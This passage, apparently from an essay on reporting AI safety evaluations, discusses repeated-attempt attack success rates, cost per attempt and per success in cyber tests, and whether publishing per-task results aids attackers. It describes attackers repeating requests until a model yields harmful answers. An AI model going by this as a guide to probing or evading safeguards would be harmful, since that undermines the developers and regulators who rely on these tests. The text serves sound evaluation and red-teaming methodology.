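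More attempts are also cheaper than they may seem. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run in AISI's cyber tests cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 per run, the invented cyber test would cost $8,000. Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests with AISI, paid up to about $20 on average for most hard challenges, though a few approached $100.

Irregular also proposes *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It converts a success rate into an attacker's budget, but an average over all tasks can mislead. In the invented cyber test, the average would be $8,000/176, or about $45, but the figure would be $200 on the four tasks with one success in 20 attempts. The average is low because six easy tasks account for 120 of the 176 successes.

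Evaluators can save money by starting with a few attempts per task and adding more only where the result is too uncertain. The Bayesian method in *Don't Pass@k* supports this, whereas the usual unbiased formula requires evaluators to fix the number of runs in advance. The objection about cost is correct for very rare harms. As the zero-success calculation showed, ruling out a small risk from an attacker with 1,000 attempts could cost millions of dollars. The evaluator should then publish the weaker bound that the budget allows instead of the stronger claim.

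### Does per-task detail help attackers?

A list of the harmful requests that a model answered would show attackers where to concentrate their effort, and some test questions contain dangerous information themselves. But readers don't need to know which task is which to check a score. For their main results, the invented reports give only the number of tasks or requests with each number of successes, and this is enough to recalculate every score in the "Results" rows. (Recalculating the baseline scores would take the same counts for the baselines.)

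With anonymous counts, readers can't compare two models task by task, which would give more precise results, or check whether the successes were on the most dangerous tasks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishing that party's statement about them. Under the EU code, regulators similarly get more information than the public.

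Attackers can learn even from anonymous counts that repeating an attempt can work. If anyone can query the model, publishing the counts gives attackers little help, because they can learn the same thing by repeating a request. Customers and regulators are less likely to run that test, so they lose more if the developer keeps the figures secret. A developer that has found a serious weakness could still reasonably delay publishing the figures until it has fixed the problem.

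### Is any value of k natural?

Every agent test needs a number of attempts, k, as well as limits on time and tokens, and no single value of any of these suits every purpose. Reporting only one attempt is also a choice of k, and it means assuming that an attacker gives up after the first failure.

For safety tests, evaluators can base the number of attempts on the threat model. For protecting models from theft, the European Commission's code describes an attacker roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If a misuse scenario specified the same budget and each attempt cost €50, the attacker could pay for 20,000 attempts. The evaluator would then reduce that number to allow for detection and for how many answers the attacker could test.

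For comparisons between models, it matters more that developers report the same values of k than which values they choose. Reporting results at k = 1, 10 and 100 wherever the budget allows would make it harder for developers to pick the most flattering number, and would be fairer to those who test more thoroughly. At present, a developer that publishes its attack success rate after 200 attempts can look less safe than a competitor that publishes only the rate after one.
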